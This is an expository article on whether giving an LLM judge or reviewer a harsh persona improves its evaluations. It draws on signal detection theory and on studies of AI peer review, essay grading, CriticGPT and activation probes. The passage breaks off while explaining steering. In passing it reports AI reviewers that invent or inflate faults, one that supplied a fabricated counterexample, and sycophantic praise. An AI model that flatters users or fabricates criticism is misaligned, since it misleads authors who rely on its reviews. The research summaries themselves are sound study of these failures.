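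Five out of six of the harsh reviewer's objections are now false, although d′ and c have not changed. If 90 of the 100 drafts were flawed, the accuracies would swap, with 86% for the harsh reviewer and 54% for the mild one. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) raises this problem for a model that assesses building damage: if a benchmark contains many positive cases, a looser threshold can raise accuracy while discrimination stays the same or gets worse. A harsh prompt that raises accuracy on mostly weak drafts may therefore be no better at telling good drafts from bad. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it stays at 70% for both reviewers whatever the mix of drafts.

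A missed flaw may do more harm than a false alarm, so the reviewer who is right more often isn't always the better choice. Switching from the mild reviewer to the harsh one catches another 40% of the flawed drafts but also raises objections to another 40% of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 drafts are flawed, that means 4 more catches and 36 more false alarms, so the switch is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If half the drafts are flawed, it is worthwhile whenever a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm. An author looking for a fatal error before submission might accept nine wasted checks to find it, but an editor who rejects a paper at each objection should not accept that many false alarms.

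### A critical persona on 1,963 conference papers

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a critical persona on whole pieces of work. The researchers had GPT-OSS 120B, the judge in the Idaho test, review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The conference had accepted 893 of them. The researchers counted the other 1,070 as rejected, including 500 that their authors had withdrawn.

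The model reviewed every paper under several personas, each of which received the conference's reviewer guidelines and a summary of related research. The critical persona was sceptical and looked for flaws, with instructions to test claims of novelty, the method and the choice of comparisons. The permissive persona assumed good faith and emphasised strengths, and the default followed the guidelines without leaning either way. Other personas had a specialty. For example, the theorist focused on the logic of the ideas, and the empiricist on data and statistics. Every review had to support its judgments with passages from the paper or the research summary, and ended with a recommendation. The table shows how well those recommendations matched the conference's decisions and gives a rating of the reviews' text.

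| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Elo rating of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 50.1% | 53.6% | 423 |
| Permissive | 50.3% | 46.8% | 880 |
| Default | 71.5% | 70.6% | 1136 |
| Theorist | 72.1% | 71.9% | 1463 |
| Empiricist | 66.1% | 67.6% | 1558 |
| All personas combined | 80.1% | 81.8% | 1657 |
| Average human reviewer | 84.1% | 83.9% | 540 |

The critical persona did no better than chance. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have a balanced accuracy of 50% and an accuracy of about 54.5%, the share of papers that were rejects. The critical persona scored almost the same, and Sahu and colleagues report that it strongly favoured rejection. An author could therefore learn almost nothing about a paper's chances from its "reject". The permissive persona erred the other way, accepting nearly everything.

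The researchers also scored the recommendations on a finer scale of five outcomes, from desk rejection (a paper turned away without full review) to acceptance as a talk. When accuracy is calculated for each outcome and then averaged, the critical persona scored 17.0% and the default 24.5%, while giving every paper the same verdict would score 20%. The critical persona had higher overall accuracy, 49.6% against 43.3%, but ordinary rejections made up about half of the papers, so always answering "reject" would have been right about half the time.

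These results don't show that the persona made the model worse at telling good papers from bad, because a lower threshold for objecting could also produce them. If the reviewer from the worked example lowered its criterion to −3 while its d′ stayed at 1.28, it would object to more than 99% of both sound and flawed drafts, and its balanced accuracy would fall to about 50%. Scores on a fine scale might have kept some of the information that separates good papers from bad, which a bare recommendation to reject leaves out.

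The critical persona's reviews also rated poorly for the quality of their text. Sahu and colleagues had another model compare pairs of anonymous reviews of the same paper, and turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The default reviews rated 713 points higher than the critical ones, which means that a default review should win about 98% of its comparisons with a critical one. The model compared the reviews on depth, clarity, helpfulness, concrete suggestions and a balanced account of strengths and weaknesses. A persona built to find flaws is at a disadvantage on the last criterion, so part of the gap comes from the choice of criteria. A low rating also doesn't mean that the criticism was wrong, since the average human review rated only 540 even though human reviewers matched the decisions best.

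The combined result of 81.8% comes from another agent, which read all the reviews and a reply written on the authors' behalf, checked the reviewers' claims against the paper, discarded those without support, and made the final recommendation. It is therefore hard to credit the result to the variety of personas alone, although errors that differ between reviewers can partly cancel out. A plain majority vote across the personas reached 75.1%.

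Conference decisions are a noisy measure of quality. Sahu and colleagues note that in experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, acceptance could vary almost randomly. This noise pulls every reviewer's measured accuracy towards chance, but it can't easily explain a 21-point gap between two prompts given to the same model on the same papers. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped determine the decisions. The greater limitation is that the test used only one model and one wording of the critical persona, and a gentler critic might have kept a usable threshold.

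### Strict judges with the right answer in hand

Strictness reduced accuracy less when the answer key was available. In Laddha and colleagues' tests of small judges, the largest drop under the strict persona was 11.91 points, for Phi-4-mini, while the best judges hardly changed. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's one-word verdicts varied by 0.08 points across all six personas, which also included ones focused on logic, safety and helpfulness.

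The researchers report accuracy but not d′, so a drop in accuracy could come from either severity or discrimination. Their explanation, that Phi-4-mini began to second-guess correct answers, suggests severity, and so does the high share of correct answers. On one set of school maths questions, the two models being judged had solved 95% and 82% of the problems. When most of the work is right, extra suspicion lowers accuracy even if discrimination is unchanged, as it did when 10 drafts in 100 were flawed.

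The strict persona did make one judge more accurate, raising Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts from 87.6% to 89.0% correct. But all six personas improved its accuracy, and the lenient one raised it further, to 89.7%, so strictness can't be the reason.

More criticism from other judges didn't help either. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give verdicts, criticise one another's reasoning and revise, for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member working alone. The best debate, among copies of one model, reached 87.0%, while that model scored 87.8% alone. The best debate among different models finished 3.3 points below its strongest member. The researchers suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident critic with the wrong answer can persuade a correct judge to change its verdict. They tested only one debate procedure, and debate may work better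 on questions with more to argue about.

Essays have no answer key, but human grades can stand in for one. Song and colleagues tested a strict judge that lowered the scores without clearly changing how well the models ranked the essays. This result resembles the worked example more than the collapse in *ReviewerToo* does.

### How cleanly severity and discrimination separate

The formulas define d′ and the criterion separately, but a prompt may not be able to change one without the other. In language models, a prompt can usually shift the criterion without reliably changing d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested prompts designed to bias a model's answers one way or the other. In the 14 comparisons where the answers weren't already near one extreme, the criterion shifted reliably every time, and d′ shifted reliably in three. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ moved by 0.14 on average, in no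 consistent direction.

If a judge only raises or lowers its threshold, its verdicts should also all flip the same way, whereas if it starts to weigh the evidence differently, some should flip in each direction. The strict-to-lenient test of safety judges fits the first pattern, though it changed the written policy rather than the persona. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports 515 flips from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe across five models. The newest of the five, GPT-5.6-sol, flipped 59% of its verdicts, all towards safe.

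The threshold can also move unintentionally. When the same experimenters added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly towards unsafe.

Detailed prompts make judges stricter, which can also be read as trading one kind of error for another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* defines leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes that come from accepting a wrong answer. With detailed prompts, leniency fell while accuracy barely changed, so the judges made about as many mistakes as before but split them more evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

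*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both numbers directly. Five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence always included a customer review that exposed the problem. Every prompt described the model as an independent quality-control reviewer. The experiment varied the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked its own work. The table gives the pooled results for the version in which the customer reviews had no restaurant names.

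| Assistant's account | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

A detailed account made the models reject good recommendations. Accuracy fell by ten points but d′ did not fall, so an evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures would have wrongly concluded that the models had become worse at spotting errors. The apparent rise in d′ means little, because d′ is imprecise when hit rates are this close to 100%. The effect also varied widely by model, with the most detailed accounts raising the false alarm rate from 58% to 96% in one Qwen model but much less in two versions of Claude Opus.

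Chen and colleagues calculate that in 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, moving from no account to a detailed one would catch 7 more errors but reject 105 more good recommendations. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if missing an error does about fifteen times as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation.

Some settings change both discrimination and the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) varied temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and measured how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Temperature changed this discrimination as well as the criterion, although it was expected to affect only the criterion. Discrimination changed partly because the model can give a different answer at a different temperature, and its confidence then applies to that new answer. A persona could have a similar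 effect on a review, because it can lead the model to write different reasoning before the verdict.

The two bell curves also differed in width in all 42 of Cacioli's conditions, although the formula for d′ assumes that they are equally wide. Suppose the curve for flawed drafts is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for sound ones, and their centres are 1.5 of the sound curve's standard deviations apart. A reviewer that objects to 10% of sound drafts would then have a measured d′ of 1.43. If it lowered its threshold until it objected to half of them, its measured d′ would fall to 1.00, even though the curves had not changed. A small change in d′ after a harsher prompt is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer has become more or less discerning.

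### Why a rude prompt can look like a smarter one

Studies of harsh or rude prompts often contradict one another, and a shift in severity can explain why. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) had eight models score how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. The models scored 3,498 query-passage pairs that people had already scored, although the three most expensive models saw only 40% of them. The prompts assigned no persona and kept the scoring instructions the same, but the text around those instructions varied across five levels of politeness, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to elaborate gratitude, with three wordings of each.

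DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only judge with a large, consistent response to the prompt's tone. With a neutral prompt, its scores were on average 0.54 points higher than the human ones. The rudest prompts made it stricter and raised its agreement with the human scores from 0.43 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most deferential prompts also made it stricter and raised agreement by nearly the same amount, so the improvement was not specific to rudeness.

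Zhang and Li predicted the direction of such changes with a simple formula. Let Δ be how far a judge's average score lies above the human average under a neutral prompt, and D the change in its average under another tone. Then:

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

A negative A means that the tone has brought the judge closer to the human average. A harsher tone helps a lenient judge only if it lowers scores by less than twice the original error. For DeepSeek, Δ is 0.54. Lowering its scores by 0.3 would leave them 0.24 too high, so A would be −0.30 and agreement should rise. If the tone lowered them by 1.2 instead, they would be 0.66 too low, A would be 0.12, and agreement should fall.

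The prediction held reasonably well. Across judges and tones, A and the change in agreement had a rank correlation of −0.68, even though the researchers calculated them from separate sets of queries. The quality of the rankings barely changed. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of how well the ten top-ranked passages are ordered, the largest average change was 0.011, though some passages did swap places. The ruder prompt would therefore do little to help a user pick the best of five drafts, but it might change whether a draft gets a 2 or a 3.

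Tone made little difference for most judges, and the rudest prompts also discouraged explanations, which could itself have affected the results. One deferential wording lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, but two equally polite wordings didn't, so an apparent effect of tone may come from a single phrase.

### Twelve graders and one pile of essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides data to check whether harsher models are also better graders. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All of them used the same instructions, so the differences come from the models and not from personas. The table shows five of the twelve.

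| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The models' severity ranged over 219 points, but their correlations all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 and Nova Lite were almost equally harsh, yet Opus had the highest correlation of the twelve models and Nova Lite the lowest. The six harshest models had an average correlation of 0.52, and the six mildest 0.51. A model's harshness is therefore practically no help to a student trying to judge whether it ranks essays well.

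The same study shows what correcting severity can achieve. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each model's average difference, and then removed it from the model's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. The rest came mainly from disagreement about particular essays, which no fixed adjustment can remove. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite had failed 56% of all the essays when the human score was a pass. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. That is far better than before, but it still puts a quarter of the students on the wrong side of the line. (The human scores came from websites where students practise, so they contain errors of their own.)

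A prompt that makes a reviewer harsher by roughly the same amount on every draft has the same effect as this correction, but is less precise because the user doesn't choose the amount. The required amount can also differ between weak and strong work. In a second collection of English essays, the models were harsher on stronger essays in two of the four sets, harsher on weaker essays in one, and showed neither pattern in the other.

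### When harshness helps

A harsher prompt helps when the reviewer is too lenient for the required standard and its judgments already distinguish good work from bad to some extent. Three studies of AI peer review show why both conditions matter, though they compared different models with human reviewers and did not test a harsh persona.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared scores for 200 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers. Human reviewers gave the accepted papers a median score of 6 and the rejected ones a median of 4, as did models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. It still separated the two groups, though less clearly than the other models, so a prompt that lowered its scores by two points would bring them into line with the human ones, but would make the other two models too harsh.

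In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the models' average scores barely differed between weak and strong papers. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Two models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. *PRISM* (2026) found a similar result for written criticism. Human reviewers' criticism was heavier for papers that were later rejected, but none of the five AI reviewers showed a significant difference.

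Assuming that a model starts out too lenient is also risky. The judges in the tone study generally did, and so did GPT-4o when it scored conference papers. But GPT-4o was too strict when it made the final decisions, and eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve graders scored more harshly than humans before anyone asked them to. When Dong and colleagues altered models directly to make them readier to act, the effect also depended on the starting point. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too ready to act, while discrimination did not change significantly. Training the models on the right answers did raise discrimination, but a persona prompt cannot supply those answers.

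The student's flashcards abstract has only one serious fault, which is that keener students may have chosen to use the flashcards. If the reply to a plain request omits or plays down this self-selection problem, a harsher prompt may put it first. Any further objections will be minor or false if the plain reply already states the problem clearly.

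## Are the extra faults real?

Suppose a critical persona lists five faults in the flashcards abstract. The first, that keener students may have chosen the cards, is the serious one. The second, that the abstract doesn't give the number of students, is false, because it gives the number as forty. The third is that a study of one course is fatally narrow, but using one course is a real limitation, not a fatal one. The fourth, that the work needs a stronger theoretical basis, could be said of almost any study. The fifth, that nobody can judge a six-point gap without knowing how widely marks vary, is fair, and a human reader might well have missed it.

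A score of 3 out of 10 does not show which of these objections led to it, so researchers have started to check AI reviews one criticism at a time. Because most of them did not give the model a harsh persona, any conclusions about critical personas drawn from their results are inferences.

### Four kinds of extra criticism

An invented fault is one the work does not have. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5's review of a paper projecting air pollution in China. Claude objected that the paper failed to correct for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine particles, but the paper contained an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it.

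Other faults are real but inflated. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, describes an accepted paper whose human reviewers noted that its main measure lacked formal validation, a moderate weakness that the authors later resolved. An AI system raised the same issue but wrote that the measure "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure", which, if true, would justify rejecting the paper.

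A generic complaint fits nearly any paper in the field. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a Sakana AI system that writes and reviews machine-learning papers. Its review of one such paper asked for more theoretical justification, more complex datasets and more ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time). Most machine-learning papers could use all three. The reviewed paper also described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", and the review did not mention this mistake.

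Finally, some extra criticisms are valid, and the human reviewers missed them. When GPT-5.2 reviewed a physics paper for Kim and colleagues' study, it compared the authors' code with the text. The paper's main formula and its algorithm described the central calculation differently, so a reader could not tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer had caught this. The physicist who assessed the criticism was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

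Inflated faults are probably the hardest of these for an author to handle. An author can rule out an invented fault by rereading the draft, but an inflated fault is actually there, so the author may spend a month on something that needed one sentence of acknowledgement.

### Matching concerns against the official reviews

To measure these problems across many reviews, Jin collected 48 papers on AI safety and alignment from three machine-learning conferences, which had accepted half and rejected half. Language models split the official reviews into 670 separate concerns. They also recorded what the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and explains the decision, made of each concern after the authors replied. The models then split the AI reviews in the same way and looked for pairs of concerns that raised the same issue.

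Two concerns match if fixing one would fix the other; sharing a topic isn't enough. If a human reviewer of the flashcards study asked for a coin toss to decide who gets the cards, and an AI reviewer asked for random assignment, the match would be exact. If the AI reviewer also asked for a second course, the match would be partial, because fixing its concern would fix the human's but not the reverse.

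Jin tested four review systems in six configurations, using their published prompts. A single prompt from earlier research and the AI Scientist's reviewer each ran on both Claude Opus and GPT-4o. OpenAIReview, which comes from a Chicago laboratory, not OpenAI, ran on Claude Opus. MARG, in which several AI agents collaborate on a review, ran on GPT-4o. The table shows how many concerns the systems raised and what share Jin's procedure classed as decisive, meaning the review presented them as reasons to reject the paper.

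| Reviewer | Concerns per accepted paper | Decisive, accepted papers | Decisive, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Claude Opus | 11.1 | 49% | 52% |
| AI Scientist, Claude Opus | 11.7 | 36% | 37% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 7.5 | 37% | 40% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 5.3 | 25% | 34% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 4.7 | 55% | 60% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 10.8 | 10% | 21% |

Five of the six configurations presented 25% to 55% of their concerns on accepted papers as decisive, although the area chairs had treated none as blocking. That zero is partly a matter of definition, because Jin assumes that no concern about an accepted paper was blocking. Committees do accept papers with serious flaws.

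The comparison between the last two columns depends less on that assumption. With the single prompt on Claude Opus, about half the concerns were decisive whether the conference had accepted or rejected the paper, so an author could learn little from seeing a fault described as fatal in such a review. The accepted papers were also final versions, revised after review, so they should have given the systems less to object to.

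The systems found serious faults. On rejected papers, the single prompt on Claude Opus raised 68% of the concerns that had decided the outcome, compared with 44% of all official concerns, but it also raised others in equally grave language. Even in the best configuration, only 36% of the concerns presented as decisive on rejected papers matched one that the area chair had considered decisive. MARG looks much better calibrated, but its low rate of decisive concerns comes partly from a long list of mild ones. Among its three most severe concerns per accepted paper, 28% were presented as decisive, and it found only 31% of the faults that had decided rejections.

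These figures depend on how Jin measured severity. Most of the systems don't label a concern as fatal or minor, so a language model inferred the label from section headings, the strength of the wording and any scores. The single prompt produces a section of potential reasons for rejection, and anything listed there counted as decisive. Phrases such as "mathematically impossible" pushed a concern towards fatal. A critical persona that changed only the tone would therefore probably raise the decisive share too. Human authors judge severity by much the same cues, so the measure may still reflect how alarming the review would seem to them.

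Between 42% and 83% of the AI concerns on accepted papers matched nothing in the official reviews. Jin calls these phantoms, but two annotators who examined 200 unmatched concerns from a separate audit judged many of them legitimate. This is unsurprising, because human reviewers don't write down every weakness they could. Other unmatched concerns were harmful. For example, OpenAIReview claimed that a proof in one highly rated paper contained an algebraic error and supplied a fabricated counterexample. The single prompt's unmatched concerns about the same paper were mostly plausible suggestions. Counting unmatched concerns treats fabricated errors and plausible suggestions as the same kind of error.

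### The reviewer told to reject when unsure

The AI Scientist's reviewer is close to a critical persona. *The AI Scientist* describes a system prompt that casts the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and instructs it to be "critical and cautious". If a paper is bad or the model is unsure, it should "give it bad scores and reject it". This last instruction lowers the threshold for objecting, because any doubt counts against the paper.

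The developers tested the prompt on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. GPT-4o, which also saw one example review, rejected 96% of the papers that the conference had rejected, but also 76% of those that the conference had accepted. The developers then ignored the model's verdict and accepted any paper that it had scored at 6 or above. Wrongful rejections fell to 39%, and correct rejections fell to 69%. The signal-detection criterion c moved from −1.23 to −0.11. The scores contained some information about quality that was missing from the harsh verdicts.

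The same prompt did not make every model harsh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and the developers had to set its cut-off at 8. They didn't test the prompt without the instruction about being unsure, so the effect of that instruction is unknown.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested the reviewer, using GPT-4o, on five papers that human reviewers had accepted and five that they had rejected. It rejected nine of the ten and recommended one that the humans had rejected. (They count four accepted papers among the nine, but their other figures imply all five.) They found that the reviews raised valid concerns about methods and bias but lacked depth and often missed a paper's broader contribution.

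They also had it review seven manuscripts that the AI Scientist itself had written. It was right to reject all seven, but its reasons were largely wrong, so a user who checked only the verdicts would have thought it was working well. It often complained that the research used a single small dataset, which was true, but only because the experimenters had supplied just one. It overlooked missing sections and flawed results, although one manuscript contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here" and four reported wrong or made-up numbers.

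Ten papers are too few to establish a rate, but Jin found the same lean in a larger sample. In that sample, the AI Scientist's reviewer accepted only 8% of the accepted papers when it ran on Claude Opus and 4% when it ran on GPT-4o. Jin's version left out the example review, which may have affected the result. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the project's Automated Reviewer now predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers. That result covers only verdicts, and the seven manuscripts show that a correct verdict can be based on the wrong faults.

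### Recent models, checked by experts

Newer models with better tools produce mostly true criticisms when nobody tells them to be harsh. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI models, which could search the web and read the supplementary files and code. Each model could raise at most five criticisms and had to support them with evidence, such as quotations from the paper.

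The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance and then decided whether the evidence was sufficient. The table shows the results averaged over papers. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
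| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth acting on. The other two models also beat the best human on this measure, but by margins too small to distinguish from chance. Human reviewers hadn't raised about 26% of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct, almost the same as the 84% for criticisms that a human had also raised. This is the best evidence that a point's absence from human reviews is little reason to doubt it.

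The scientists' written comments suggest that misjudging the severity of faults was a bigger problem than inventing them. Of 260 comments about weaknesses, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms, 46 were about overly harsh or irrelevant demands, and 37 were about false claims that something was missing from the paper. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were absent, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them.

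A critical persona seems more likely to worsen this problem than to fix it, since it raises severity without adding knowledge of the field. The study didn't test a harsh prompt, so this is an inference. Severity is also hard for people to judge. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but agreed on significance, which had three levels, only 60% of the time.

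In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve review systems for false objections in another way. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and planted 357 errors in copies of them, ranging from typos and slightly wrong figures to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. Each system also reviewed a clean copy of every paper. Panels of language models, using mathematical software and code, then decided which objections to the clean copies were false.

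Their false-positive rate is the share of a system's objections that are clearly false, whereas F is a share of sound drafts. The rate was generally low. Excluding two small open models, it was below 9% for every system on astrophysics papers. On machine-learning papers, it was below 10% for six of the remaining nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. The type of objection mattered more than the system. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of objections about general problems such as inconsistencies.

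These low rates are compatible with Jin's high ones because the audit tested something narrower. It covered only definite claims of error and excluded points open to interpretation. A criticism such as "The sample is too small to support any conclusion" would probably never have reached the panel, and the audit did not test whether a true weakness was fatal. It therefore gives some reassurance that the faults are not invented, but very little that they are not exaggerated. Also, none of the audit prompts that Zubeldia and colleagues describe assigned a harsh character. The simplest was an instruction to write a report "as if you were a journal referee".

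### Does catching more faults mean inventing more?

OpenAI encountered this trade-off when it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for errors in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors hid bugs in code written by ChatGPT and rated critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to identify the hidden bug, but longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and reported more bugs that did not exist. Models that reported nonexistent bugs more often also found more real ones.

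The researchers built a way to choose a point on this trade-off. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total:

total = quality score + m × number of passages criticised

A reward model trained on the contractors' ratings supplied the quality score, and m set how much each criticised passage added to the total. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises three passages, while another scores 1.7 and criticises five. With m at 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the shorter critique wins. With m at 0.2, they are 2.6 and 2.7, so the longer one wins. When m was higher, the selected critiques caught more of the real problems but also included more spurious ones.

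Training, however, could improve both the number of bugs caught and the accuracy of the critiques. CriticGPT caught more of the naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, and a larger share of its claims were true. Human checking also helped. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted or edited its comments, the teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. An author who checks each objection against the draft does a similar job.

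The audit shows that a prompt can sometimes escape the trade-off too. Zubeldia and colleagues compared the one-sentence referee prompt with 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. On astrophysics papers, the long prompt raised the share of planted errors that Claude Opus 4.7 caught from 37% to 53%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 1.0% to 5.2%. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 went from catching 64% of the errors to 81%, while its false objections to the clean copies fell from 12 to 9. (Its false-positive rate still rose, because it made only 69 objections instead of 131.)

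The long prompt gave the models a procedure. "You are a ruthless reviewer" doesn't include instructions to recalculate a percentage or compare the abstract with the results, so such a persona is more likely to act like a higher m, adding both real and spurious faults. No experiment here tested this directly.

Demanding a fixed number of faults carries the same risk, and setting a maximum appears to be safer. In an automated benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study, GPT-5.4 could raise up to five criticisms of each paper. It averaged 3.6, and an AI judge rated 94% of them correct, significant and well supported. When the limit rose to fifteen, the model averaged 7.4 criticisms and the judge rated 95% of them that way, while coverage of the human reviewers' best points rose from 27% to 42%. The model stopped at about half the higher limit, but the student's demand for five faults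 would not allow it to stop early.

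## Does the persona reveal a withheld judgement or produce a different one?

Suppose the student's plain request produces compliments on the flashcards abstract, while the Reviewer 2 prompt produces the objection that keener students may have chosen the cards. The model may have detected the problem the first time and left it out to keep the reply polite. There are at least two other explanations, and both give the student less reason to trust the next harsh review.

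On the withheld-judgement account, the model detects the fault as it processes the draft, but habits from post-training keep it from mentioning the fault until the persona removes that restraint. On the character account, the persona makes the model write what a harsh referee would write. Harsh referees often complain about self-selection, so the complaint could appear whether or not the draft deserves it. On the prompt-dependent account, the model has no judgement of the draft until prompted for one. The plain request and the Reviewer 2 prompt produce different judgements, and neither is more the model's real opinion than the other.

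### What each account predicts

One could give a harsh, a neutral and a generous persona both versions of the abstract, the student's own and the one with the coin toss.

| | Withheld judgement | Character | Prompt-dependent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh persona, students chose | Objects to self-selection | Objects | Objects |
| Harsh persona, coin toss | Does not object | Often objects anyway | May object anyway |
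| Generous persona, students chose | Leaves the fault out | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Signs of the fault inside the model | Stay the same under every persona | Need not match what the review says | Change with the persona |

The three accounts also explain the neutral persona's review differently. On the withheld-judgement account, it is a softened version of what the model has detected. On the character account, it is what a polite assistant would write, and the polite assistant is also a role. On the prompt-dependent account, it is a third judgement.

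A user who tries several personas on one flawed draft sees only the first and third rows, where the accounts agree. Distinguishing the accounts requires testing the personas on a sound version of the same draft, examining the model's internals, or both. The answer may also differ between faults. For example, a model could withhold an arithmetic error it has detected but have no settled view on whether forty students are too few.

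### Information that the answer leaves out

The withheld-judgement account requires a model to hold information that its answer omits. Researchers look for such information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for every word or part of a word. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact about a text from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

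The most relevant probes concern judgements of written work. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They assigned no harsh or gentle persona. For each criterion, they trained a probe on 1,280 expert-rated summaries and tested it on another 320.

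The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative numbers mean systematic disagreement, Gemma scored 0.50 on coherence and −0.42 on fluency, while the probe scored 0.68 and 0.56. Gemma's own scores did better on consistency, at 0.64 against the probe's 0.56. In seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, more of the internal features that tracked quality responded to bad summaries than to good ones, which is consistent with models detecting faults they don't report.

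But the probes, unlike the models, learned how experts use the scale from more than a thousand expert ratings. A judge that ranked the summaries well but scored them all a point too high or too low would leave the same kind of gap for a probe to close. The fluency result may even come from undue strictness rather than politeness. The instructions asked for text without formatting problems, but all the summaries were in lower case, which Haldar and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the result.

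*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found a similar gap across 64 open models. On comparisons designed to mislead a judge, a small probe recovered human preferences between pairs of answers better than the judges' verdicts did. The probe's advantage largely disappeared on tasks where the judge applied a rubric and superficial features did not predict the human labels. Reviewing a draft against stated criteria looks more like those tasks. The study does not establish whether the judges used the information that the probe found.

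### Separate directions for praise and agreement

The withheld-judgement account also assumes that a prompt can remove politeness without changing the underlying judgement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models handle flattery and agreement separately. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. The user then made a claim, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and the researchers compared replies that agreed with a false claim, replies that agreed with a true one, and replies that contained praise such as "You are brilliant".

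Their method is subtraction. They averaged the activations for replies with the behaviour, averaged those for replies without it, and took the difference:

w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 3) with praise and (1, 2) without. Then w is (4, 1). It points from ordinary replies towards flattering ones, so researchers call it a direction. To test whether the direction matters, they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is working, which they call steering:

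new activation = old activation + α × w

A positive α should produce more praise and a negative α less.

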